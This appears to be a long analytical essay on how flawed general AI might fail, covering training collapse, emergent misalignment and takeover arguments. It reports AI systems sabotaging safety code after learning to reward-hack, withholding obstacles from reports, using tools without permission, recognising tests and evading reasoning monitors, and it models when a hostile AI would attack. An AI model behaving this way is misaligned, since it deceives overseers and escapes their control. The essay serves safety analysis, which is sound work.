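For its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2, Moonshot therefore added a step, described in *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025). After each update, the program finds the highest score *S* in every attention head (one of many units that do this comparison in parallel). If *S* is above 100, it multiplies the weights that produce the queries and the weights that produce the keys by

√(100/*S*)

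If the highest score is 400, both sets of weights shrink by half, which cuts the score to a quarter, or 100. Moonshot reports that it trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. About one in eight attention heads exceeded the limit at some point in the first 70,000 steps, and none did after that.

New designs can bring instability back. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek researchers reported in *mHC* that a method for widening the path between a model's layers made the loss of a 27-billion-parameter model surge after about 12,000 steps. Together, the layers could amplify a signal up to 3,000 times. The researchers fixed this by requiring the numbers that mix the signals to be non-negative, with every row and column adding up to 1. This keeps the total steady however many layers there are, and the largest amplification fell to about 1.6 times.

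People are still working on more general protection. *ZClip* (2025) proposes a clipping limit that adapts during the run, for learning rates high enough to cause spikes, and *Musec* (2026) proposes another form of clipping for optimisers like Muon. Companies are more likely to publish a smooth run than a failed one, so we can't infer from K2's record how often large runs still diverge. It does show that a run on about 20 times as many tokens as PaLM's can be stable throughout.

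### Collapse in reinforcement learning

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The common failure at this stage is that the model's outputs become less varied until it stops trying anything new, which is less obvious than a loss spike.

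Entropy measures how narrow the outputs are. If a model gives its possible next tokens the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

A model that is equally likely to choose any of four tokens has an entropy of 1.39. If it gives one token a 97% probability and each of the others 1%, its entropy is about 0.17.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the collapse as a feedback loop. Rewarding successful attempts makes them more probable, which lowers entropy. A model with lower entropy explores less and finds fewer new successes, so training reinforces an even narrower set of methods. Suppose a model uses the better of two methods in 10% of its attempts. In 16 attempts at a problem, it has an 81% chance of trying that method at least once. If the method's share has fallen to 1%, the chance is only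 15%, so training usually has no attempt with the better method to reward.

Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured this in 11 open models on mathematics and programming. Without any special measures, performance *R* followed entropy closely:

*R* = −*a* × e^*H* + *b*

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model and the data. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.8, the model scores 26% at an entropy of 1, 47% at 0.5 and 60% at zero. It can't score above 60%, because entropy can't fall below zero. In effect, the model gives up variety for better performance. The first twelfth of training accounted for about three-quarters of both the gain in performance and the loss of entropy.

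They traced the fall in entropy to tokens that were already probable and led to better results than average. Training makes these tokens even more probable, which narrows the model's choices. Their two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, limit updates for the small share of tokens where this effect is strongest. These methods kept entropy higher and raised average scores by about two percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model and about six for a 32-billion-parameter model.

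Other researchers have tried many remedies, with mixed results:

- **Adding a reward for entropy.** The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares two strengths of this reward. The stronger one was better at preventing collapse, and the model did better on tests.
- **Sampling more randomly.** According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), earlier work found that this delays collapse without preventing it. In the paper's own experiments, a method that gave more weight to uncertain tokens often failed as well, because it magnified the changes in entropy.
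- **Leaving out what the model has mastered.** *UloRL* (2025) reports that entropy fell steadily in all three models tested, but rose when training skipped tokens in correct answers that the model already considered very likely.

Some tokens matter much more than others. *R^3* (2026) cites work on "forking tokens", the few points where a chain of reasoning could go in several directions, and says that training only on these can improve results. Encouraging randomness at every token also disturbs tokens with only one sensible continuation.

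Cui and colleagues' formula describes only training without such measures. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy, and that entropy is not a reliable guide to performance on most benchmarks. But it also finds that models whose entropy collapsed further were worse at judging how likely they were to be right.

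A model whose entropy has collapsed still answers questions, often better than before training. It would also look more coherent by Hägele and colleagues' measure, because its answers vary less between runs. The collapse impairs further learning, which is a serious fault in anything meant to become a general AI, but developers can watch entropy during training and go back to a checkpoint when it falls too fast.

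### Model collapse from a model's own output

The similarly named "model collapse" is the gradual loss of variety that can occur when developers train a model on text that an earlier model wrote, train the next on that model's text, and so on. Rare things disappear first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model writes about it at the same rate. If the next model learns from 1,000 of that model's documents, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them mentions the disease, in which case no later model can recover it.

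In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained the smallest of Meta's OPT models on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later generation on the output of the one before. The ninth generation responded to a passage about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Performance declined only slightly when the researchers kept 10% of the original data in every generation's training set.

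Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, showed why the original data make such a difference. They studied fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data, which is simple enough to solve exactly. Let *c* be the error of the first model, trained on real data:

- If each generation's data **replace** the previous data, the error after *n* generations is *n* × *c*.
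- If each generation's data **join** the previous data, the error never exceeds (1 + ¼ + ⅑ + …) × *c*, or about 1.64 × *c*.

After 20 generations, the error is 20 times as large as at the start in the first case and at most 1.64 times as large in the second. In the second case, each generation's new data make up a smaller share of the total, so each generation adds less error than the one before. Small language models and image generators behaved in much the same way.

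*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) argues from another simplified model that even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, a system can stop improving as its dataset grows. This is compatible with the earlier finding that error can stay bounded, because a system can stop benefiting from more data without its quality collapsing.

Developers can also choose which model outputs to train on. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, but a program discards the wrong ones, which adds information about what is correct. Moonshot used a model to reword reliable texts for K2's training data. In a trial, a model trained on ten rewordings of each text scored 28.9% on a test of factual knowledge, compared with 23.8% for one trained on the original texts ten times. A developer who keeps the original data and checks the new data can therefore avoid model collapse. This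 could be harder for a company that collects text from the web and can't tell which parts a model wrote.

### Emergent misalignment

Training can also succeed at its intended task but damage a model's behavior elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Some of the misaligned answers praised the enslavement of people by AI, and others gave dangerous advice.

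The insecure code alone was not enough to cause the change. A model trained on secure code behaved normally, and so did one trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The original model seems to have learned something more general from the deception, roughly that it was the kind of assistant that harms its users. The researchers also trained a version to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular phrase. It gave misaligned answers only when that phrase was present, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

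In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues later found the same effect in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, though over 99% of their answers made sense. Even a model with half a billion parameters showed the effect. In the version of Betley and colleagues' work that *Nature* published in January 2026, the rate of misaligned answers reached 50% in some cases.

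A model can also learn broader misconduct from a company's real training tasks, without being deliberately trained on sabotaged code. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training. At about the point where it learned to cheat, it also got worse on tests of conduct that the training had not covered. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Because the researchers had supplied the methods of cheating, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens when a model isn't given them.

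This is the best evidence so far that a fault in one part of a mind can spread to others, the third premise of the argument about general AI. It is not evidence that such a mind would stop working. The damaged models also did not pursue one consistent goal, since four in five answers were acceptable even at a rate of 20%.

Repairs have been quick when developers knew about the fault. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers (Wang and colleagues, 2025) returned one model to normal with about 120 examples of good code. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that ordinary safety training on conversations fixed the model's behaviour there but left much of the misbehaviour in agentic tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that exercise worked better. The model still cheated, but it no longer generalised from cheating to sabotage, and misaligned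 behaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%.

### Llama 4 Behemoth and Gemini 3.5 Pro

A training run can avoid all of these failures and still produce a model that its developer decides not to release. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, which had nearly two trillion parameters and was still in training. Meta said it already outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and other leading models on several science and mathematics tests. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed the model because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. In July, the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training it but held it back because of poor results in internal tests. Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources, and Meta never released the model.

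Outside analysts at SemiAnalysis, a research firm, blamed several technical choices, including a form of attention that divided long texts into blocks and a change during training in how the model assigned tokens to its specialised parts. If they are right, the model's problems came from poor design choices rather than the lack of some unknown ingredient of intelligence, and discovering those mistakes took an expensive training run.

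Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May 2026 that Gemini 3.5 Pro would come out in June, but it did not. Business Today's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says the model fell short in programming. Google added more programming examples to its training data in late June, but they helped less than it had hoped, and it reportedly restarted training. Google said only that it was testing 3.5 Pro and other models with partners.

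By August, SemiAnalysis thought Google might have shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026). Google ranked eighth among AI developers on an index of model performance compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Meta was ahead of Google by then with a newer model, Muse Spark 1.2, so it had recovered within 16 months of announcing Behemoth.

Google recovered faster. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that by mid-November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 60 on a later version of the same index. It ranked above GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model two months earlier, and behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (65) and OpenAI's newest Astra (62). Google therefore went from missing a release in June to near the top of the index in about five months, though with a new generation of models rather than the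 one it had promised.

Neither case fits the prediction that early general AI will loop or break down, since by all accounts both models worked, though they were disappointing compared with their competitors. The cases do show that spending more doesn't guarantee a better model, which counts against the simplest version of the view that general AI only requires more of the same work.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

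In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, reportedly because the model behaved deceptively. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites the New York Times for the cancellation.

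Unlike Meta and Google, OpenAI has openly given its reasons for withholding the model. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) attributes them to Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems. The model did not reliably stay within its limits and permissions, and it did not report accurately on its work. In one task it tried to use a tool or service without permission. Origo adds that the fault came partly from an improvement, because OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle. That persistence may also make a model try harder to get past restrictions people have set on purpose.

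The previous model had seemed to solve this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But a score of zero does not rule out failures. A model that passes 100 independent trials could still have a true failure rate as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), and that limit applies only to situations like those in the test. On 9 September, OpenAI added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI cancelled the next version less than three weeks later.

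Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later, on 17 November. By then OpenAI had also resumed training its most capable models after a pause, and had cut off their internet access. Cutting off access limits what a model can do wrong during training but does not change its inclinations. The extra safety work did not make the new model less capable. According to OpenAI figures reported by Mynavi News, it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost.

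Its conduct was only partly fixed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's assessment that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. An AI office manager with this fault might say it had dealt with the month's bills without mentioning that the bank had rejected one. Inaccurate reporting was one of the two reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1. But the assessment compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1, so GPT-6.2 may still be more honest about its work than the cancelled model was.

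OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi concludes that equal scores on alignment tests mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become less informative as models improve. That may be too strong, since a model can recognise a test and behave the same way outside it. But a model's ability to recognise tests makes this kind of repair harder to verify than the others. A loss spike appears on a graph within minutes, and a model that is weak at programming fails programming tests, but a model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass every check its developers run and still have the fault.

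## Whether a flawed general AI would fail harmlessly

The faults of an early general AI are reassuring only if they stop the system before it does serious harm, or make it fail at harmful tasks in ways that people can notice and survive. Some people who expect many such faults are reassured by them, because a system that can't run an office for a month seems unlikely to endanger the world. But a fault can also leave a system running and make it dangerous, as bad brakes do to a car.

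### A design that contradicts itself

Loosemore (2014) argued in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that a general AI with a dangerously wrong design would break down or repair itself. He was replying to scenarios about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In one, from the psychologist Gary Marcus, programmers tell an AI to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. In another, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI trained to recognise smiling faces fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of them. In both scenarios, the AI would carry on despite its programmers' protests.

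The argument runs as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI understands its own limits. It knows that its abstract concepts are vague, that its knowledge goes out of date, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it often has to stop a line of reasoning early for lack of time.
2. It therefore knows that some of its conclusions will be wrong.
3. In the scenarios, its design treats every conclusion as final, even when its makers show that the conclusion must come from a programming error. Loosemore calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
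4. No intelligent system could tolerate the contradiction between knowing that it makes mistakes and acting as if it didn't.
5. So the AI either breaks down before it becomes a threat, or changes its design to remove the contradiction. The new design would take its makers' objections into account, which would make it safe.

Loosemore thinks the contradiction is specific to one kind of design, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. It stores facts and goals as explicit statements and picks the plan with the highest expected value. He prefers systems in which huge numbers of small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy many weak constraints at once, so that no single goal statement determines what the system does. He says nobody has built a logical AI with human-level abilities, while about seven billion people are examples of the other kind. People show that such minds can be intelligent,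 but they are weaker evidence that such minds would be safe, since some people are dangerous.

The weak point is the fourth premise, because a system can allow for the chance that it is wrong and still act. Suppose an AI office manager is 95% sure that a bill is genuine. Paying a genuine bill on time saves a $200 late fee, and paying a fake one loses $1,000. The expected gain from paying is 0.95 × $200 − 0.05 × $1,000 = $140, so it pays. The calculation already includes the fact that about one such payment in twenty will be a mistake. If the owners said that the bill was fake, the manager would lower its estimate and probably withhold payment. Nothing in this process would cause it to break down or redesign itself.

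A longer version of the argument avoids this problem. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore argues that an AI that ignored overwhelming evidence about the dopamine plan would probably have ignored evidence throughout its development, and so could hardly have become superintelligent. This is a good reason to think that an AI with generally bad judgement would not become powerful, but it covers only faults that also damage the AI's ordinary work. A company would soon stop using an AI manager that never accepted correction about invoices, but a manager with a slightly wrong goal could predict, plan and learn as well as any other.

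### Knowing what the designers meant

Yudkowsky replied to this sort of argument in a 2011 paper on machine values. He argued that an agent has nothing beyond its code, so it will correct its programmers' mistake only if something in the code makes it do so. In his view, people who expect otherwise are imagining a ghost in the machine, an agent that reads its own code, sees the mistake, and kindly does what the programmers meant.

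In decision theory, an agent of the logical kind chooses the action *a* that maximises

*EU*(*a*) = sum over outcomes *o* of Pr(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

where *U* is the value its code assigns to each outcome. Discovering what the programmers really wanted changes the agent's beliefs about the world, which appear in the probabilities. It doesn't change *U*. The agent may even use the discovery against the programmers, because it can now predict when they will try to switch it off.

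Rob Bensinger made a related point in a 2013 essay answering an earlier version of Loosemore's argument. Its title, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, summarises the objection. Bensinger added that programmers have to give an AI its goals while it is still too simple to understand what they mean. By the time it understands the programmers perfectly, it already has goals, and if those are wrong, it has no reason to adopt the right ones.

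A reader put the same objection to Loosemore under the longer essay. Suppose programmers write code to maximise a quantity, B001, that is their best attempt at defining benevolence, and the finished AI realises that they would have preferred B002. The reader asked why the AI would switch if switching produces less B001. Loosemore answered that the reader had assumed the conclusion. He said the scenarios concern an AI whose makers did their best to make it benevolent in the ordinary sense, and his argument was about what the AI would do if it found that its code didn't match that sense. Another reader replied that Loosemore was using "benevolence" in two senses, since the AI has the coded version as its goal and need not have any opinion about the ordinary one.

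Loosemore also offers a practical answer. Designers can include code that compares the AI's plan with the programmers' stated intentions before the AI acts. Yudkowsky had called that an extremely good idea but warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might find it easier to rewire their brains than to improve the code. Loosemore asks why the AI wouldn't check with them before rewiring their brains. He argues that it would skip the check only if its designers had ranked efficiency above checking, and they could easily do the opposite.

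This is reasonable advice, but accepting it means giving up the original claim that an AI would make itself safe however badly people had designed it. Its safety would now depend on people designing its checks well, and checks can be faulty too. For example, an AI office manager told to get approval for any purchase over $500 might split a $1,200 purchase into three, following the rule without doing what its owners wanted. A third reader asked what happens if developers get the intelligence right but the friendliness only 90% right. The argument from contradiction doesn't cover that case, because a slightly wrong goal need not contradict anything.

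Language models are more like the design Loosemore favoured than the one he criticised. They consist of huge numbers of small elements, have no explicit list of goals, and usually understand what people mean by a loosely worded request. To that extent, he was right that general systems need not be absurdly literal. But he also expected such systems to be inherently stable, whereas in the experiments on emergent misalignment, training on a few thousand examples of bad code was enough to make a language model praise enslaving people.

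### Attempting a takeover and succeeding at one

In an essay on the first AGI, titotal makes the more modest claim that a faulty AI might well turn against people but would lose. A reader's summary, which titotal accepted as fair, was that an AI's ability to achieve its goals will fail in unfamiliar situations, just as its good behaviour might.

In the discussion that followed, titotal distinguished the threshold at which an AI is intelligent enough, and has few enough faults, to escape and attack humanity from the threshold at which it could win. Titotal thinks the second is much higher, so a great many AI systems should pass the first before any passes the second. The early attacks would fail and put everyone else on guard.

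The case for a wide gap starts from the fact that all complex software has bugs and all people have mental flaws. In *The bullseye framework*, titotal (2023) therefore expects general AI to have both unless somebody shows otherwise. Developers remove the faults that affect the work they sell and leave most of the others. For example, Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories did not harm his chess, so chess alone would never have corrected them. Nobody tests an AI's ability to conquer the world, so a plan to do it would rely on many abilities whose faults nobody had found.

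An AI could look for its own faults, but it would have to use the same faulty reasoning to find them. Titotal gives the example of an AI that is almost certain the Earth is flat and explains away all evidence to the contrary. Bayes' rule shows when this would happen:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the belief is true / probability if it is false)

If the AI starts with odds of 10³⁰ to 1 in favour of a flat Earth, and each photograph from space is 1,000 times likelier if the Earth is round, ten independent photographs bring it to even odds. Enough evidence can therefore overcome near-certainty. A false belief can last for ever only if the AI interprets evidence wrongly. For example, if it thinks conspirators would produce the same photographs whatever the Earth's shape, the likelihood ratio is 1 and no number of photographs will change its mind.

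Titotal also argues that a takeover would involve steps that no one, however intelligent, can calculate in advance. One example is guessing a stranger's password on the first try from a record of their chats. Another is designing proteins that assemble into a working factory, which requires experiments because models of chemistry are approximate. Experiments would take the AI time, and it would make mistakes that people might see.

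Combining an AI's motives with its abilities gives four cases:

| | Would not try to take over | Would try to take over |
|---|---|---|
| **Could not succeed** | Flawed tool | Warning shot |
| **Could succeed** | Friendly superman | Human extinction |

One story in titotal's essay supposes that one AI in a million is friendly and one in a billion is capable of conquest. If 1% of the others openly rebelled, there would be about ten million failed rebellions for every AI that could have won, and governments would respond long before there were that many. The figures are only illustrative, and the result depends on treating each AI as independent of the others. In practice, a company runs millions of copies of one model, all with the same abilities and faults. If one copy could succeed, the others probably could too, so the number of earlier failures depends on how many different models developers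 build.

One of the essay's readers doubted that takeover skills would go untested, because companies will want AI that can plan strategy, persuade people, find weaknesses in computer systems and run large organisations. An AI that could do all this for a multinational would already have much of what it needed to seize power. The reader added that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, which suggests that such abilities improve together. Another reader replied that what matters is being stronger than everyone else, including other AI systems, and that specialists usually beat generalists. Both may be right. If so, the safety of a flawed general AI would depend more on its competitors than on its flaws.

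Even if titotal is right, the failures would not be harmless. A flawed tool can hurt people by accident or in the wrong hands, and titotal's examples of a warning shot include a rogue AI that kills ten million people before someone stops it. titotal argues that humanity would probably survive, but accepts that there may be a great deal of death and destruction first.

### Quick repairs and patient systems

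One of the two main objections from Titotal's readers was that developers would quickly close the gap between the thresholds by fixing early versions until one had lost the faults that made it safe. Titotal replied that developers debug a product only in the areas it is meant for, so nobody would fix the political judgement of an AI designed to make paperclips. But an AI that needs its developers to fix each area separately is not very general. An educated person who needs to know a new subject can find books and learn it, and a general AI should be able to do the same.

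The speed of past progress is also in dispute. Go programs went from beating good players to beating the best within months. Titotal thinks a takeover would be more like driving, where learning is slow because experience has to come from the real world and rare events matter. That comparison supports a long gap for skills that a system can learn only by using them on people, but a much shorter one for breaking into computers, which a program can practise on other computers at its own speed.

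The other objection is that an AI clever enough to attack would know about its own faults and wait until it had fixed them. A reader gave the example of a robot that has never done a backflip and might well fall on its first try. A sensible robot would choose a plan without backflips, or find an innocent reason to practise. Titotal answered that some steps can't be avoided or practised, since there is no training data for running a secret worldwide conspiracy.

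Waiting also has a cost, which titotal uses to predict premature rebellions. Developers keep building new AI, and a newer one with different goals might overtake a patient plotter or replace it. Suppose an AI has a chance *q* of succeeding if it attacks now and *s* if it waits, and a chance *d* that something displaces it in the meantime. Attacking at once is the better choice when

*q* > *s* × (1 − *d*)

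If *q* is 10% and *s* is 90%, the AI should attack only if it thinks its chance of being displaced is above 89%. If *q* is 0.1%, the threshold rises to 99.9%. A badly flawed AI therefore has more reason to wait than a slightly flawed one, if it judges its own chances correctly.

An AI that overrates its chances behaves differently. If its real chance of success is 0.1% but it believes the figure is 50%, it will attack once it thinks the risk of displacement exceeds 44%. Premature rebellions would therefore come mainly from overconfident systems. The Princeton team found that agents' confidence in their answers has come to match their accuracy more closely. This is less encouraging in light of the risk of rebellion, because the same improvement that makes agents better assistants would make a hostile one less likely to give itself away by attacking too soon.

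One reader of *The bullseye framework* argued that an early attack would offer little reassurance. If the AI attacks because it expects another hostile AI to overtake it, people have very little time to use the warning. If it attacks because it expects safe and powerful AI to arrive, people were about to be safe anyway. But a failed attack might change what developers and governments do, which partly determines what sort of AI comes next.

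### The first dangerous failure

Engineers usually make things reliable by letting them fail and fixing what went wrong. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky argues that this method stops working once an AI is capable enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. He says people have to get the goals right the first time they run such a system, which he calls the first critical try, because nobody would survive a mistake to learn from it.

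The claim allows for any number of earlier failures. Developers can learn a lot from systems too weak to be catastrophic, but Yudkowsky worries that the lessons may not carry over to stronger ones. He expects some faults to appear only in a system that can deceive its makers or has a realistic chance of escaping them. He also thinks it doesn't help much if one careful company stops at a weak and safe system, because others will later build a stronger one. A reader made the same point to titotal, arguing that people will keep building more capable AIs as long as the world survives each one. Titotal replied that this ignores how each failure changes the conditions for the next attempt, through regulation, better security and more safety research.

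How much a failed attempt helps people depends on whether they notice it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *q*. If it fails, people notice with probability *c* and put a stop to all further attempts. Otherwise the AI, or another copy of it, tries again. The chance that an attempt eventually succeeds is

*P* = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *c*)

If the AI has a 1% chance of success per attempt and people have a 50% chance of noticing each failure, *P* is about 2%. With the same chance of success, *P* is about 50% if people notice only one failure in a hundred.

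The formula also shows that a flawed AI's chance of taking over depends on how many attempts it gets. Small errors ruin most long plans, so a single attempt would very likely fail, but a defender who misses most failures gives the AI many attempts. The same reasoning applies to lesser harms such as theft, where an agent that usually fails can still do damage if it loses nothing by failing.

Yudkowsky and titotal agree that a hostile AI's first success could be final. Titotal expects a long series of visible failures first, by AIs with the same intentions but less ability, while Yudkowsky expects the most important faults to stay hidden until the system is strong enough to act on them. Crashes and loops don't help decide between these views, because we can't learn from them what the system would do if it worked.

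### When delaying a failure makes it worse

If small failures are useful warnings, preventing them may be a mistake. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne develop this into an argument against safety measures in general, but they offer it as a puzzle and invite readers to find the faulty premise.

They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now. Their version for AI has four premises:

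1. A safety failure will certainly happen. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the time of its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Suppose that a failure in the first year would kill 10,000 people, and that this toll doubles every year as AI grows more powerful. A safety measure that delays the first failure from the first year to the fourth raises the toll to 80,000. The measure does harm if failure is certain, but it is worth having if it also reduces the chance of any failure to less than one in eight, because the expected toll is then below 10,000.

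The first premise therefore needs examining. If the chance of failure stays at 5% a year, a failure will eventually happen. If it starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of ever having a failure is only about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues accept that safety could improve in this way but say that it must improve faster than the danger grows. In the second example, if the harm a failure would cause doubles each year while its probability halves, the expected harm stays about the same every year, and the total grows without limit.

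They give three reasons to doubt that safety can improve fast enough. Safety measures depend on regulators, the people who write the code, and other bottlenecks that can only become so reliable. Near-perfect safety also needs very fine control, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. And even if powerful AI helped with the safety work, so that safety and danger grew at similar rates, the danger would still sometimes exceed the safety, and each lapse would do more damage than the last.

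Another objection to the argument is that we should consider later failures as well as the first. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly but still saves 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues agree that we should save the village, but they reply that with AI nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless, and a small early one might lead people to prevent them.

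That reply depends on people learning from small failures, which titotal also expects. Cappelen and colleagues are generally less hopeful about this. They respond to the view that a worse first failure would teach people more by arguing that institutions apply lessons slowly and that their argument applies again to each new system. They concede in a footnote that they have no decisive reply to someone who thinks one severe failure would end the development of dangerous AI.

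The argument seems most convincing for repairs that, like chalk, keep a system working without limiting the damage it can do. Suppose an AI office manager keeps crashing, so its owners let it pay only small bills. If a repair stops the crashes, they may let it run the payroll, and a wrong goal that used to cost them a few dollars a month could then empty the account. Much of ordinary product development consists of such repairs, and developers will make them whether or not anyone calls them safety work. The argument also fits Sohl-Dickstein's suggestion that an incoherent system wastes much of its ability, since a more coherent one could put the same ability to worse use.

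Other measures work more like a rope, limiting the damage when something goes wrong. These include spending limits, isolated copies and the ability to restore an earlier state. Logs make problems easier to notice. Cappelen and colleagues discuss handles fixed to the rock, which help the climber up but also let her slow her fall, and they accept that these could be a great idea. They also don't object to ordinary measures to limit harm, unless these encourage people to build powerful AI faster. The owners of the office would therefore be wise to keep the spending limit after they fix the crashes.

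### How faulty systems have behaved

Existing agents are faulty enough to test parts of these arguments, though not the claims about superintelligence. The Replit assistant that deleted a live database had no plan to harm anyone. It did the damage in one step and could not undo it, so the compounding errors that make long plans fail did not protect its users. A fault is more likely to be harmless when causing harm would take many steps and people can interrupt them.

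AI systems have shown little sign of the self-repair that Loosemore predicted. People had to find the cheating in the Darwin Gödel Machine and the overstepping that led OpenAI to withdraw GPT-6.1 Astra, and neither fault had stopped the system from working. These systems are far from superintelligent, so Loosemore could reply that they don't understand their own fallibility well enough to repair themselves. Even if he were right, general AI would still go through a period of being capable, faulty and unable to correct itself.

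Titotal's expectation that failures will prompt a response has more support. OpenAI paused training and limited internet access, and measures like these make the next attempt harder. But the response was brief and incomplete, since within two months OpenAI released a replacement that still left known problems out of some of its reports.

Failures may also be getting harder to detect, since that replacement seemed better than earlier models at recognising tests and, in some tests, at evading monitors. In the formula for repeated attempts, harder detection lowers *c*, the chance that people notice a failure. If *c* falls faster than developers remove the faults, an AI that fails less often could still be more likely to eventually succeed at something harmful.

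## What the difficulty means for timelines and for the first projects

When general AI arrives partly determines how much time people have to get better at catching dangerous failures. Forecasters have used two main methods to estimate the difficulty gap in years. Some list everything that must go right by a certain date and multiply the probabilities. Others start from tests that AI systems pass, or soon will, and add the time needed to get from passing tests to doing the job.

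### Multiplying the requirements

In 2023 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on the timing and risks of AGI. Its judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put it at 0.4%. Both worked on AI, Allyn-Feuer at the drug company GSK and Sanders at OpenAI, and neither was hostile to the technology.

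Their target, taken from the contest rules, was AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They set that cost at $25 an hour and assumed that the AI must already be in use on a large scale. They listed ten requirements and estimated the chance of meeting each one, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

| Requirement by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
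| Someone finds a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail the work | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail the work | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
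| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The 16% for running costs lowers the total the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the human brain as their best guide to how much computation AGI would need. They estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and expected hardware to improve by at most a factor of about 100 within 15 years.

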